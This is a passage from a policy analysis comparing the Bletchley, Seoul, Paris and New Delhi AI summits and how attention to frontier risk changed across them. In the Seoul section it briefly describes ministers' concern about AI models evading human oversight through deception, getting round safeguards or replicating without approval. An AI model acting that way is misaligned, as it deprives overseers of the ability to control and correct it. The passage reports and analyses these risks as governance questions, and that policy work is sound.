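Recurrence needs the most care, because two governments may come to worry about the same thing independently. Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and in mid-2026 he saw signs that cybersecurity fears following Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview were changing governments' calculations. Such a shock could revive interest in frontier risk even if Bletchley had never happened. That renewed interest would support the first framing only if governments then used the definitions, scientific report and institutes that date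 from 2023 instead of creating new ones.

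## Whether Seoul's wider agenda weakened the focus on frontier risk

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was a small interim meeting, with leaders attending online and ministers in Seoul, and it produced the first agreed texts that can be used to test the four accounts. Wang Yun-jong, a South Korean national security official, said the agenda now included innovation and inclusivity so that participants could discuss AI's benefits as well as its risks "in a balanced manner", according to Michigan Public's *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024).

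South Korea had a national interest in widening the agenda. President Yoon Suk Yeol's science adviser hoped the summit would help make the country one of the world's three leading AI powers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. But Britain accepted the wider agenda too. Yoon and Sunak called innovation, safety and inclusivity "fundamental priorities" in a joint article quoted in The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). A senior Korean official also expected "noticeable progress" beyond Bletchley in defining the risks and how to assess them, so the hosts meant both to widen the agenda and to be more precise about risk.

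### Three goals and three texts

Governments agreed three texts at Seoul, all included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. They recognised safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and said international discussions of AI governance should cover all three.

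This formula connects the goals without ranking them. The joint agenda at Bletchley had been about frontier risk, but under the Seoul formula a summit could spend most of its time on investment or access and still be pursuing an agreed goal.

The leaders said little else about frontier AI and did not repeat Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm. Only one sentence in their nine paragraphs mentions frontier AI. It recognises the "particular responsibility" of developers and "notes" the safety commitments that 16 companies had just made. Kurbalija later remarked on the same weak verb in the Paris statement.

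The leaders at Seoul annexed to their declaration a Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which is about safety alone. It lists steps their governments might take, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and creating evaluations together. It also states an ambition to build an international network, which became the network of AI safety institutes. Even here, the leaders call safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", so they treat it partly as a means to another goal.

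Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. It is the longest of the three texts and contains nearly all the detail on frontier risk.

### Why China's name is missing

Of the 28 countries that the UK government listed under the Bletchley Declaration, 25 adopted the Ministerial Statement. Brazil, China and Ireland did not, although Ireland was represented through the EU. Mexico and New Zealand, which were not on that list, also adopted the statement.

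China is absent from the two leaders' texts because the hosts did not invite it to the leaders' session. A Korean official told The Asia Business Daily that discussions about whom to invite had centred on the previous year's attendees. China had been at Bletchley, so the official presumably meant the smaller "like-minded" group there. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the hosts had followed Bletchley's practice of inviting China only to the ministerial meeting.

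The same practice had a larger effect at Seoul because the inner group issued the main declaration there. China therefore had no say in the three-goal formula and could not sign it.

China took part in the ministers' sessions at Seoul but appears not to have signed the Ministerial Statement. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists China among the governments at the sessions but not among those that adopted the statement. Landi's *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (2024) also reports that China joined the talks without signing, but gives no reason. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* welcomes China's part in the discussions without mentioning the missing signature. The Asia Pacific Foundation of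 Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese representatives signed a ministerial statement, but China is on neither the British nor the Japanese list of signatories.

A Chinese refusal to take frontier risk seriously is an unlikely explanation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a Beijing-based social enterprise, reports that Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line in January 2024. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations that March. In July it held a ministerial roundtable where more than 30 countries discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the company commitments at Seoul.

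China may have objected to the forum more than to the subject, though this is an inference from its conduct elsewhere and no Chinese statement confirms it. The ministers at Seoul wrote that they were building on priorities discussed the day before, at a session to which China was not invited. In July 2024, China led a UN resolution on building AI capacity, which the United States and more than 140 other countries co-sponsored.

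### What the ministers wrote about frontier risk

The Ministerial Statement is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about what could go wrong, though it leaves out some of Bletchley's concerns.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | "Intentional misuse", with special concern about biotechnology and cybersecurity | Meaningful help to non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons |
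| Control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Evading human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting without human approval |
| Scale of harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "Severe" |
| Cybersecurity and disinformation | Both named | Neither named |
| Thresholds | None | A plan to identify them, with proposals before the Paris summit |

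The new wording on control describes behaviour that a testing team can look for. Autonomous replication, for example, means that a model copies itself without permission. The ministers also distinguished a model's capability to evade oversight from its propensity to do so, since a model might be able to deceive its overseers but rarely do so. They asked for more evidence about systems with advanced "agentic" capabilities, which carry out long tasks on their own, and acknowledged the need to prevent the "misuse or misalignment" of such systems.

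The ministers created no new duties on weapons, but they linked the new risk to legal obligations that most governments already accept. They cited the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors.

External testing also gained wider support at Seoul than at Bletchley, where only the inner group had endorsed it. All 27 countries recognised an "increasing role" in promoting external evaluations of frontier models, at least those developed in their own jurisdictions that could pose severe risks.

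Much of this was close to what some Chinese experts wanted. In March 2024, participants at a Beijing meeting led by Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists had agreed on five red lines for AI: autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. Three of the five appear in the Ministerial Statement. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, cited that meeting in his address to the ministers and urged them to define red lines internationally, test for early warning signs wherever companies develop frontier models, and agree in advance what would happen if a model crossed a line.

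Of the statement's 19 paragraphs, six are on safety and seven are on innovation (four) or inclusivity (three). The other six are preamble (two) and the way forward (four). The innovation and inclusivity paragraphs cover topics such as better access to AI resources for small firms and universities, low-power chips, digital literacy, and joint research with developing countries.

The change was smaller than the new headings suggest. About three of Bletchley's ten paragraphs were mainly about benefits or development, compared with seven of Seoul's 19, or a little over a third. Seoul's safety section has slightly more words than its innovation and inclusivity sections combined, and two of the closing paragraphs return to risk.

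The ministers' choice of verbs is better evidence for the view that safety lost ground. They say they are "committed" to something four times, always in the sections on innovation or inclusivity. In the safety section they "recognize", "acknowledge", "affirm" and "plan". These commitments are often vague, such as "supporting an environment conducive to AI-driven innovation", but the ministers were evidently more comfortable promising to support AI than to restrain it.

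### The promise to propose thresholds

The most consequential passage on safety, near the end, sets out the ministers' plan to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. An agreed threshold would have filled a gap in Bletchley's definition of frontier AI, which set none.

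The ministers made a modest promise. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, and they named no government or institute to write them. The British announcement was bolder, describing countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In its headline, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the 27 nations as setting "red lines", although the article also said that the statement lacked specificity.

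Much of the follow-up work took place at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with a long-standing programme on AI policy. It opened a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI on 26 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds*, and later extended the deadline to 1 October, as the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* announced. OECD staff and researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI also surveyed experts that autumn. They invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part, and asked how far they agreed with 98 statements.

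Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, reported the results. They distinguished several kinds of threshold that the Seoul promise had run together:

- a risk threshold, set by the probability and severity of harm;
- a capability threshold, set by what a model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate;
- a red line, meaning a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards;
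- a training compute threshold, set by the computing resources used to train the model.

The ministers had asked for both a level of risk and a list of dangerous capabilities, and it is hard to derive either from the other. A tester can check whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, but estimating how much that raises the probability of an attack requires assumptions about who would try and what else they would need.

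The experts agreed mainly on what makes a good threshold. They said outsiders should be able to verify it, governments should be able to enforce it, and neither companies nor governments should set it alone. They warned that companies might underestimate risks to stay below it. They disagreed about what role computing power should play, how to justify a particular threshold and how many levels there should be. Some doubted that thresholds suited AI at all. The survey may also have somewhat overstated support for thresholds, since it had no direct question about whether they were appropriate and may have implied that they were.

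The researchers presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group in November 2024 (OECD, 2025). As the Paris summit approached, the Centre for Future Generations cited the Seoul promise in its *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, but complained that many governance problems remained unaddressed or uncoordinated despite general agreement that they mattered.

Thresholds were discussed at a two-hour side event to the Paris summit. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) gives the programme for the event, which AISI helped to organise at an engineering school outside the city on 7 February 2025. The page also mentions the ambition that 27 countries and the EU had agreed at Seoul. Speakers included people from the EU's AI Office, AISI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, and the first panel was called "Why (or why not) thresholds?"

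The discussion summarised in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* helps explain why thresholds are hard to set. American aviation regulators require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Some participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure for frontier AI, because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have only a short record of incidents. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. Participants also noted that developers' own frameworks were converging on similar dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomy.

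The organisers ended with open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. They invited readers working on the answers to write to a British government email address. The 27 governments do not appear to have made a joint proposal before or after Paris. In August 2025 Schuett and colleagues still found it unclear "what specific thresholds would be appropriate and how they should be set". The European Union had included thresholds in its law and code of practice, but these were the rules of a single jurisdiction.

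The wider agenda is at most a partial explanation for this. Even specialists in the subject could not agree on how to set a threshold, and a summit confined to safety would have had the same problem. Such a summit might, however, have obliged ministers to report back. Instead, the deadline fell at a summit that another country was organising, and no government was responsible for meeting it.

### Dilution or deepening

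In *The AI Safety Summit process*, written for the British charity One World Trust, Robert Whitfield called Seoul "a shift away from safety". He cited the loss of "safety" from the summit's title, the absence of detailed discussion of risks and the lack of any way to enforce the promises. He is right about enforcement, but his complaint about detail fits only the leaders' Declaration, not the Ministerial Statement. He also attributed the Declaration to 27 nations, when only ten and the EU had adopted it.

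CSIS analysts saw "some merit" in the view that Seoul's extra topics had diluted what made Bletchley unusual among the many diplomatic efforts on AI. But they thought Seoul had still mattered, because more countries were founding safety institutes and the organisers had persuaded eleven signatories to have the institutes cooperate.

The two host governments described the outcome differently on the day, though both accounts were accurate about the Ministerial Statement. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, announced "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda", in which companies would set limits on what they release and countries would decide at what point risks become severe. Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, said that governments had established safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance, and promised to share successes in low-power chips.

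On the risks themselves, then, Seoul is better described as deepening the focus than weakening it. Ministers from countries as different as India, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and the United States signed a statement that AI systems might deceive people and replicate without permission. This also counts against the strongest form of the claim that governments never shared an agenda, although agreeing on a danger required very little of them.

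Frontier risk's place on the agenda is better described as diluted. Heads of government said less about it than at Bletchley, and ministers made their firmest promises on other subjects. France, the next host, had adopted all three texts. It could use a formula that Britain had helped to write to justify giving most of the programme to innovation and inclusion, and it could let the thresholds lapse without breaking any firm promise.

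## Why the Paris summit moved away from safety and who refused to sign

France held the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, President Emmanuel Macron wanted the event to convey optimism about AI and attract investment to France's AI industry. Britain and the United States attended but declined to sign the closing statement, and they appear to have objected to quite different things.

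### The programme and the money

The organisers divided the summit into five workstreams. The law firm Akin Gump listed their aims in *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*:

- Public interest AI: open public infrastructure that brings social, economic and environmental benefits.
- Future of work: using AI to raise productivity and well-being.
- Innovation and culture: support for innovators in every sector, above all the creative industries.
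- Trust in AI: ways of building trust that rest on a scientific consensus about safety and security.
- Global AI governance, which the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) said should be both effective and inclusive.

Safety was therefore part of the plan, within one of the five workstreams. The organisers could draw on the scientific consensus in the first full International AI Safety Report, the work of about a hundred experts, which had come out shortly before. Yet Ó hÉigeartaigh, in the RUSI commentary, recalled that the report was discussed in a back room. Other organisations hurriedly booked hotels around Paris for presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks.

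The companies were partly responsible for the summit's move away from safety. Many had written the frameworks they promised at Seoul, but CSIS found that none presented one at the summit. They showed new products instead.

Anne Bouverot ran the summit for Macron and had earlier led the sceptical French AI commission. The newsletter Transformer reported in *Leaked* that she had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". At least one of the most senior organisers therefore did not believe in frontier risk, so lack of time was not the only reason the summit gave it less attention.

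The summit was also much larger than Bletchley, where Britain had capped attendance at 100. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris. More than 800 people had worked in preparatory groups since the summer of 2024, well before the change of government in Washington. The surrounding week of events included a scientific conference, a cultural weekend and a business day at Station F, a Paris start-up campus.

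Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. He advertised France's nuclear electricity to companies planning data centres with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, then announced €200 billion for Europe. According to CSIS, more than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that, and the Commission would add €50 billion.

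### What the signatories kept and what they left out

The French presidency released the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on the second day. The signatories' priorities, set out in six numbered paragraphs, include wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, good outcomes for workers, sustainability and better coordination of international governance. They also list the qualities they want AI to have, starting with "open" and "inclusive" and ending with "safe, secure and trustworthy".

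The Paris statement covers the earlier summits in three sentences. It commends Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on AI safety, notes the voluntary commitments launched there, and promises to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the statement. Governments dropped misuse and loss of control, Britain's two priorities in 2023, and kept misinformation, which Britain had wanted to leave to other forums.

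| Subject | Bletchley and Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "Catastrophic" at Bletchley, "severe" at Seoul | Absent |
| Misuse for weapons, loss of control | Both described, in most detail at Seoul | Absent |
| Risk thresholds | Proposals hoped for before Paris | Absent |
| Outside testing of frontier models | A growing role for governments | Absent, though "audit" is among the skills that a new platform will support |
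| Company safety commitments | Noted by leaders at Seoul | Noted again |
| Scientific assessment | A report commissioned at Bletchley | No mention of the report; support for a planned UN scientific panel |
| Information integrity | Disinformation named at Bletchley, not by ministers at Seoul | The only risk named |

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the statement built on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. This overstates the connection, because the signatories praised the earlier summits but took up none of their unfinished work, including the thresholds.

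Last-minute bargaining cannot explain why the Paris statement had so little substance. Transformer had published a draft dated 30 January that was almost identical to the final text. The organisers added little more than the number of countries represented, the founders of a new platform, and a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI. Large meetings do tend to produce statements with little substance. Jessica Galissaire, an expert quoted by Euronews (2025), said that when so many countries draft together, the search for a common denominator often ends in platitudes.

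The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all EU member states had endorsed the statement by the evening of 6 February. By the time delegates arrived, it was close to a finished document for them to accept or reject.

### Who signed

Published counts of the signatories differ slightly. The French presidency's list has 73 numbered lines but only 57 states, because Estonia appears twice and the last part consists of organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. A copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries, and the only organisations it lists are the European Union and the African Union Commission.

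About twice as many countries signed in Paris as at Bletchley, including seven African states, up from three. China and Brazil signed, though neither had adopted the ministers' statement at Seoul, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing offered China's cooperation on AI security, according to PYMNTS. This fits the earlier inference that China had objected to the forum at Seoul more than to the subject. Defenders of a wider agenda can fairly count the broader range of signatories as a gain.

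Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 also signed the Paris statement. The other six were Britain, the United States, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, as Wildeford pointed out. Ó hÉigeartaigh described such absences as refusals, but without a stated reason from any of the last four, their absence is weak evidence of protest. It is more significant that 22 governments that had warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 accepted a text that did not mention it.

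### The American refusal

American policy had changed three weeks before the summit. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, ending the duty to report safety tests. Three days later he signed an order calling for a national AI action plan. The head of the US AI Safety Institute then stepped down, leaving the institute's future uncertain, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*. In *Emergency blog post*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, discussed parts of the coming plan that he heard in Vice President JD Vance's Paris speech.

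Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and be free of ideological bias, that his government would avoid excessive regulation, and that AI would make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

US Vice President JD Vance argued against safety rules mainly on grounds of competition. He said the United States led in AI because it had left its innovators free to experiment. He argued that regulation does the most damage to small firms, citing companies that pay endless compliance costs under the EU's data protection law or block European users. Large incumbents often ask for regulation, he said, and when one requests safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent.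 He added that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

The French AI commission had used much the same argument against American rules. The argument is worth considering for any proposed rule, but it is a poor reason to reject them all, since an incumbent can ask for a rule that is also needed. Vance took his examples from European laws on personal data and online content, which apply to many firms. Rules for frontier models would fall mostly on the few companies able to build them, at least if governments set the threshold high enough to spare the start-ups and graduate students he wanted to protect.

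Vance said more about security, promising to guard American AI and chips against theft and misuse and to stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities that threaten Americans. He also said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". He ended by comparing AI to a sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette that he had held, saying it was dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool of liberty in the right ones. This comparison covers only misuse. Vance did not discuss loss of control, the other half of the Bletchley agenda, which is a danger even when AI is in the right hands.

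Vance's supporters thought his speech had changed the subject of the AI debate for everyone. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises it as a complete rejection of European-style precaution, but does not explain why the United States did not sign the Paris statement, which Vance did not mention in the speech. The signatories proposed no regulation, favoured open models and wanted to avoid market concentration, which should have suited a speaker so suspicious of incumbents.

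The American government declined to explain why it refused to sign, according to the Law Gazette, but The Times reported in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* that the administration objected to the references to inclusivity and sustainability. CSIS reported similar objections, along with one to the emphasis on multilateralism. Transformer had anticipated the problem when it read the draft.

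The Times also reported, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, that the United States had insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. France refused the last two conditions, since the final text calls for sustainable AI and refers repeatedly to the UN. The final text omits existential risk, but so did the draft of 30 January. Unless the Trump administration had made its demands in its first ten days, the French organisers left the subject out without American prompting.

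### The British refusal

Britain explained its refusal to sign only briefly. A spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later, a minister repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025).

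The criticism is accurate on both points. The signatories call for "a global reflection" on governance and "take notes" of discussions in other forums. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a version circulated on 7 February, had at least said that the signatories had worked towards a map of who governs what, but the organisers went back to the vaguer sentence. National security does not appear in the final text.

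These defects may not explain the refusal. In Seoul, Britain had adopted a leaders' declaration that also contained little about risk, although a much more detailed ministerial statement came with it. A government that finds a non-binding text too weak can usually sign it and ask for more. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what Britain disagreed with. A British source cited by PYMNTS said the government had objected to particular wording that it could not get changed. This is plausible because the text changed little after January, but neither the spokesperson nor Twycross identified the wording.

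Britain may instead have been following the United States. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at AISI, told Transformer before the summit that if the Americans declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider declining too. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it left open the chance to work closely with American partners. Trump was also imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect British exports, which gave Britain reason to be careful. Downing Street denied any American influence and said the decision was about Britain's own interest in balancing "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

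The public record does not settle whether Britain refused to sign simply because the United States did. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris the same week, which counts against that explanation because sustainability was reportedly one of the subjects the Americans objected to.

The two governments' objections were therefore nearly opposite. The United States reportedly wanted less in the statement, especially about the UN, the environment and inclusion, while Britain wanted more on governance and security. Removing the passages that annoyed Washington would have left even less on global governance. Security is perhaps the one subject where a redraft could have appealed to both, since Vance had raised it himself. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

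### What the critics thought France had missed

Some safety advocates rejected the statement for a third reason. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the draft worse than nothing and quoted another commentator, Daniel Eth, who thought the United States should refuse to sign a text that avoided weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The United States did refuse, but apparently for other reasons.

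Scientists also criticised the summit. Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the neglected report, wrote that the summit had "missed this opportunity". He said AI posed major risks that leaders needed to take much more seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

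Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also spoke of a missed opportunity in a statement the company published. He expected AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He was harsher in a podcast interview excerpted by Reece (2025), predicting that people would look back in those years and some of those at the conference would "look like fools".

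Amodei and the researchers thought the summit had missed different opportunities. Amodei's first demand was that democracies keep their lead in AI and pay more attention to controlling the supply of chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by contrast, thought that a race between the leading nations was the most direct path to losing control of AI, and he wanted agreements that included China. Amodei's second demand, which was closer to the Bletchley agenda, was that governments enforce openness about companies' safety plans and support outside testing for cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. Vance had told governments to distrust leading developers who asked for safety regulation, as Amodei was doing here. Amodei's third demand, that governments measure and prepare for AI's effects on jobs, was already partly on the French programme.

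The organisers answered that they had moved from warnings to projects. The Foreign Ministry had presented the summit as a place to promote concrete initiatives for AI in the public interest. Nine governments, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, founded a platform and incubator to support open data, computing, audit and training. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the International Energy Agency would lead an observatory on AI's energy use and that major companies had joined a coalition for sustainable AI. The coalition's press pack, *Lancement d'une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025), called the summit a decisive turning point because it put AI's environmental impact at the centre of high-level discussion.

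These projects had a serious argument behind them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in a speech published by the United Nations that a handful of people held power over AI, and that the world must not divide into AI "haves" and "have-nots". Some independent observers also offered praise. Nick Moës, head of the policy organisation The Future Society, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an important step forward and the platform promising. He also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks. Rebecca Finlay, the head of Partnership on AI, told Axios that the right people were having the right conversations, though her organisation was a signatory.

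France's projects were more concrete than the passages on safety, but those passages were vague. The statement contains no budget for the platform. The observatories on energy and jobs would collect information, as the International AI Safety Report does. If gathering evidence about AI's electricity use counts as action, gathering evidence about its misuse arguably should too.

Macron did not share Vance's hostility to rules. In his closing address, given after Vance had left, he too called for less red tape but argued that people would not trust AI without regulation, according to DW.

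### Whether frontier risk had lost its sponsors

The United States rejected the agenda that had replaced Bletchley's, but it was not asking for a return to the Bletchley agenda. The new administration had revoked its predecessor's main safety measure before the summit, and its vice president told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. If The Times was right about Washington's conditions, the Americans would have objected to a paragraph on existential risk had France written one.

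Britain's position is harder to classify. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and must be avoided at all costs, a statement Ó hÉigeartaigh quoted with approval. The government therefore still held the belief behind the first summit. Yet it explained its refusal by citing national security, a phrase that easily covers a terrorist with a bioweapon but much less easily a model that evades its own developers. It did not object that France had dropped loss of control, thresholds, or the scientific report that Britain had commissioned. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact told the BBC that by not signing, Britain risked its credibility as a leader on safe AI. That charge would have been difficult to sustain if Britain had defended its own agenda more clearly.

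The 22 other Bletchley countries that signed did not make their support conditional on restoring frontier risk to the text either. A government could sign a text that omitted the risk and still take it seriously, and the EU was then writing rules for the most capable models. But the signatures suggest that few governments cared enough about having the subject in a summit declaration to hold out for it. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the Bletchley signatories shared a firm commitment, though it is less of a problem for the view that the serious work had moved elsewhere.

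Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies. India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, was already expected to host the next one.

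## What the New Delhi summit kept and what it dropped

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in the week of 16 February 2026, the first in the series to be held in the Global South. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts attendance at 300,000 and describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". S. Krishnan, the most senior official at India's IT ministry, said the summit's open admission was meant to democratise it.

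Few observers disputed the direction of the change. Bhatt (2026), in *From Safety to Impact*, wrote that the framing had "shifted decisively" towards spreading AI, adopting it and using it for development. The New Delhi Declaration supports this view, as it contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety".

### Why India put access and development first

Krishnan had explained the priority the previous September, in a speech that the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, quoted before the summit. He called AI probably the last chance for countries of the Global South "to truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old". On this view, the main danger for a poorer country is lacking the computing power, data and skills to use powerful AI when it arrives.

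Prime Minister Narendra Modi made a similar case when he opened the summit. According to his office's website, PMIndia (2026), he said the world must democratise AI and make it a tool for inclusion and empowerment, particularly in the Global South. He also set out a vision under the acronym M.A.N.A.V., which included ethical systems, accountable governance and national sovereignty. Of those three, only sovereignty appears in the declaration.

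ISAS, a South Asian studies institute in Singapore, wrote that the Modi government's agenda aimed to direct cooperation towards social and economic results and to ensure that developing countries were not "passive recipients" of rules made elsewhere. Developing countries had a real grievance about this, since few African governments had been at Bletchley.

India also had a national interest in the summit, as every earlier host had. In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, listed three goals. Countries would discuss using AI to empower people and promote innovation, India would present itself as "the service provider for AI for the whole world", and the summit would widen access to computing power, datasets and algorithms. Transformer found it telling that he listed access last. Khaleej Times reported that India also expected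 more than $200 billion of investment over two years.

These are good reasons to give development most of the programme, but weaker reasons to say nothing about frontier risk. India had treated the two as compatible when it signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which both covered development and dangerous capabilities.

### Seven pillars and ten uses of "voluntary"

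The organisers arranged the summit around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or pillars. India chaired a working group on each pillar with co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The final declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has a short passage on each pillar, each ending with an initiative or a document.

| Pillar | What came out of it | What the endorsers do |
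|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter to promote access to basic AI resources | "Take note" of it |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI across regions | "Take note" of it |
| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note | "Recognize" its development |
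| Science | A network linking institutions that use AI in research | "Take note" of it |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | "Take note" of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development | "Take note" of them |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure | "Recognize" that the principles would guide them; "take note" of the playbook |

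The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, three of them followed by "non-binding". It sets no budget, deadline or target for any of the seven pillars.

Access and jobs filled most of the New Delhi text, but the endorsers only took note of the charter on access and the principles on retraining. Ministers at Seoul had gone further, saying they were "committed" to improving access to AI resources. This weakens the argument that later hosts corrected Bletchley's priorities. If they had, one would expect governments to promise more on access and jobs as they promised less on remote dangers.

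The New Delhi Declaration also says little about present harms. It does not mention human rights, privacy, bias or transparency, although governments had mentioned human rights at each of the three earlier summits. It also drops the Paris signatories' wish to avoid market concentration. The trade unions and civil society groups that had criticised Bletchley for neglecting workers would find little in it beyond support for "reskilling".

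### The passage on secure and trusted AI

Three sentences of the declaration, about a hundred words in total, still deal with the safety agenda. In the first, the endorsers call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for trust and for economic and social benefits. In the second, they recognise the importance of security in AI systems, of "industry-led voluntary measures", of technical solutions, and of policy frameworks that allow innovation while promoting the public interest. The third introduces the Trusted AI Commons.

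The New Delhi text contains a phrase similar to one in the Bletchley declaration. In 2023, governments declared that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent", according to the UK government's copy of the declaration. In New Delhi, they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" "remains important". The similarity may be coincidence, because the phrase is common in diplomatic texts. But the two sentences serve the same purpose, and the later one refers to "aspects" instead of "risks" and no longer describes the work as urgent.

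The passage is also vague about what security means. It could cover thieves stealing a model, criminals misusing one, or a model acting against its operators' wishes, which call for quite different precautions. AFP's report, carried by Khaleej Times, says the declaration struck a cautious tone on risks from misinformation and surveillance to devastating new pathogens, but none of those risks appears in the text.

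The Trusted AI Commons is the most practical item. A government without its own testing institute could use shared benchmarks to examine a model before relying on it, and poorer countries probably need that more than Britain does. Its relevance to frontier risk depends on which tests people contribute, which the endorsers did not specify.

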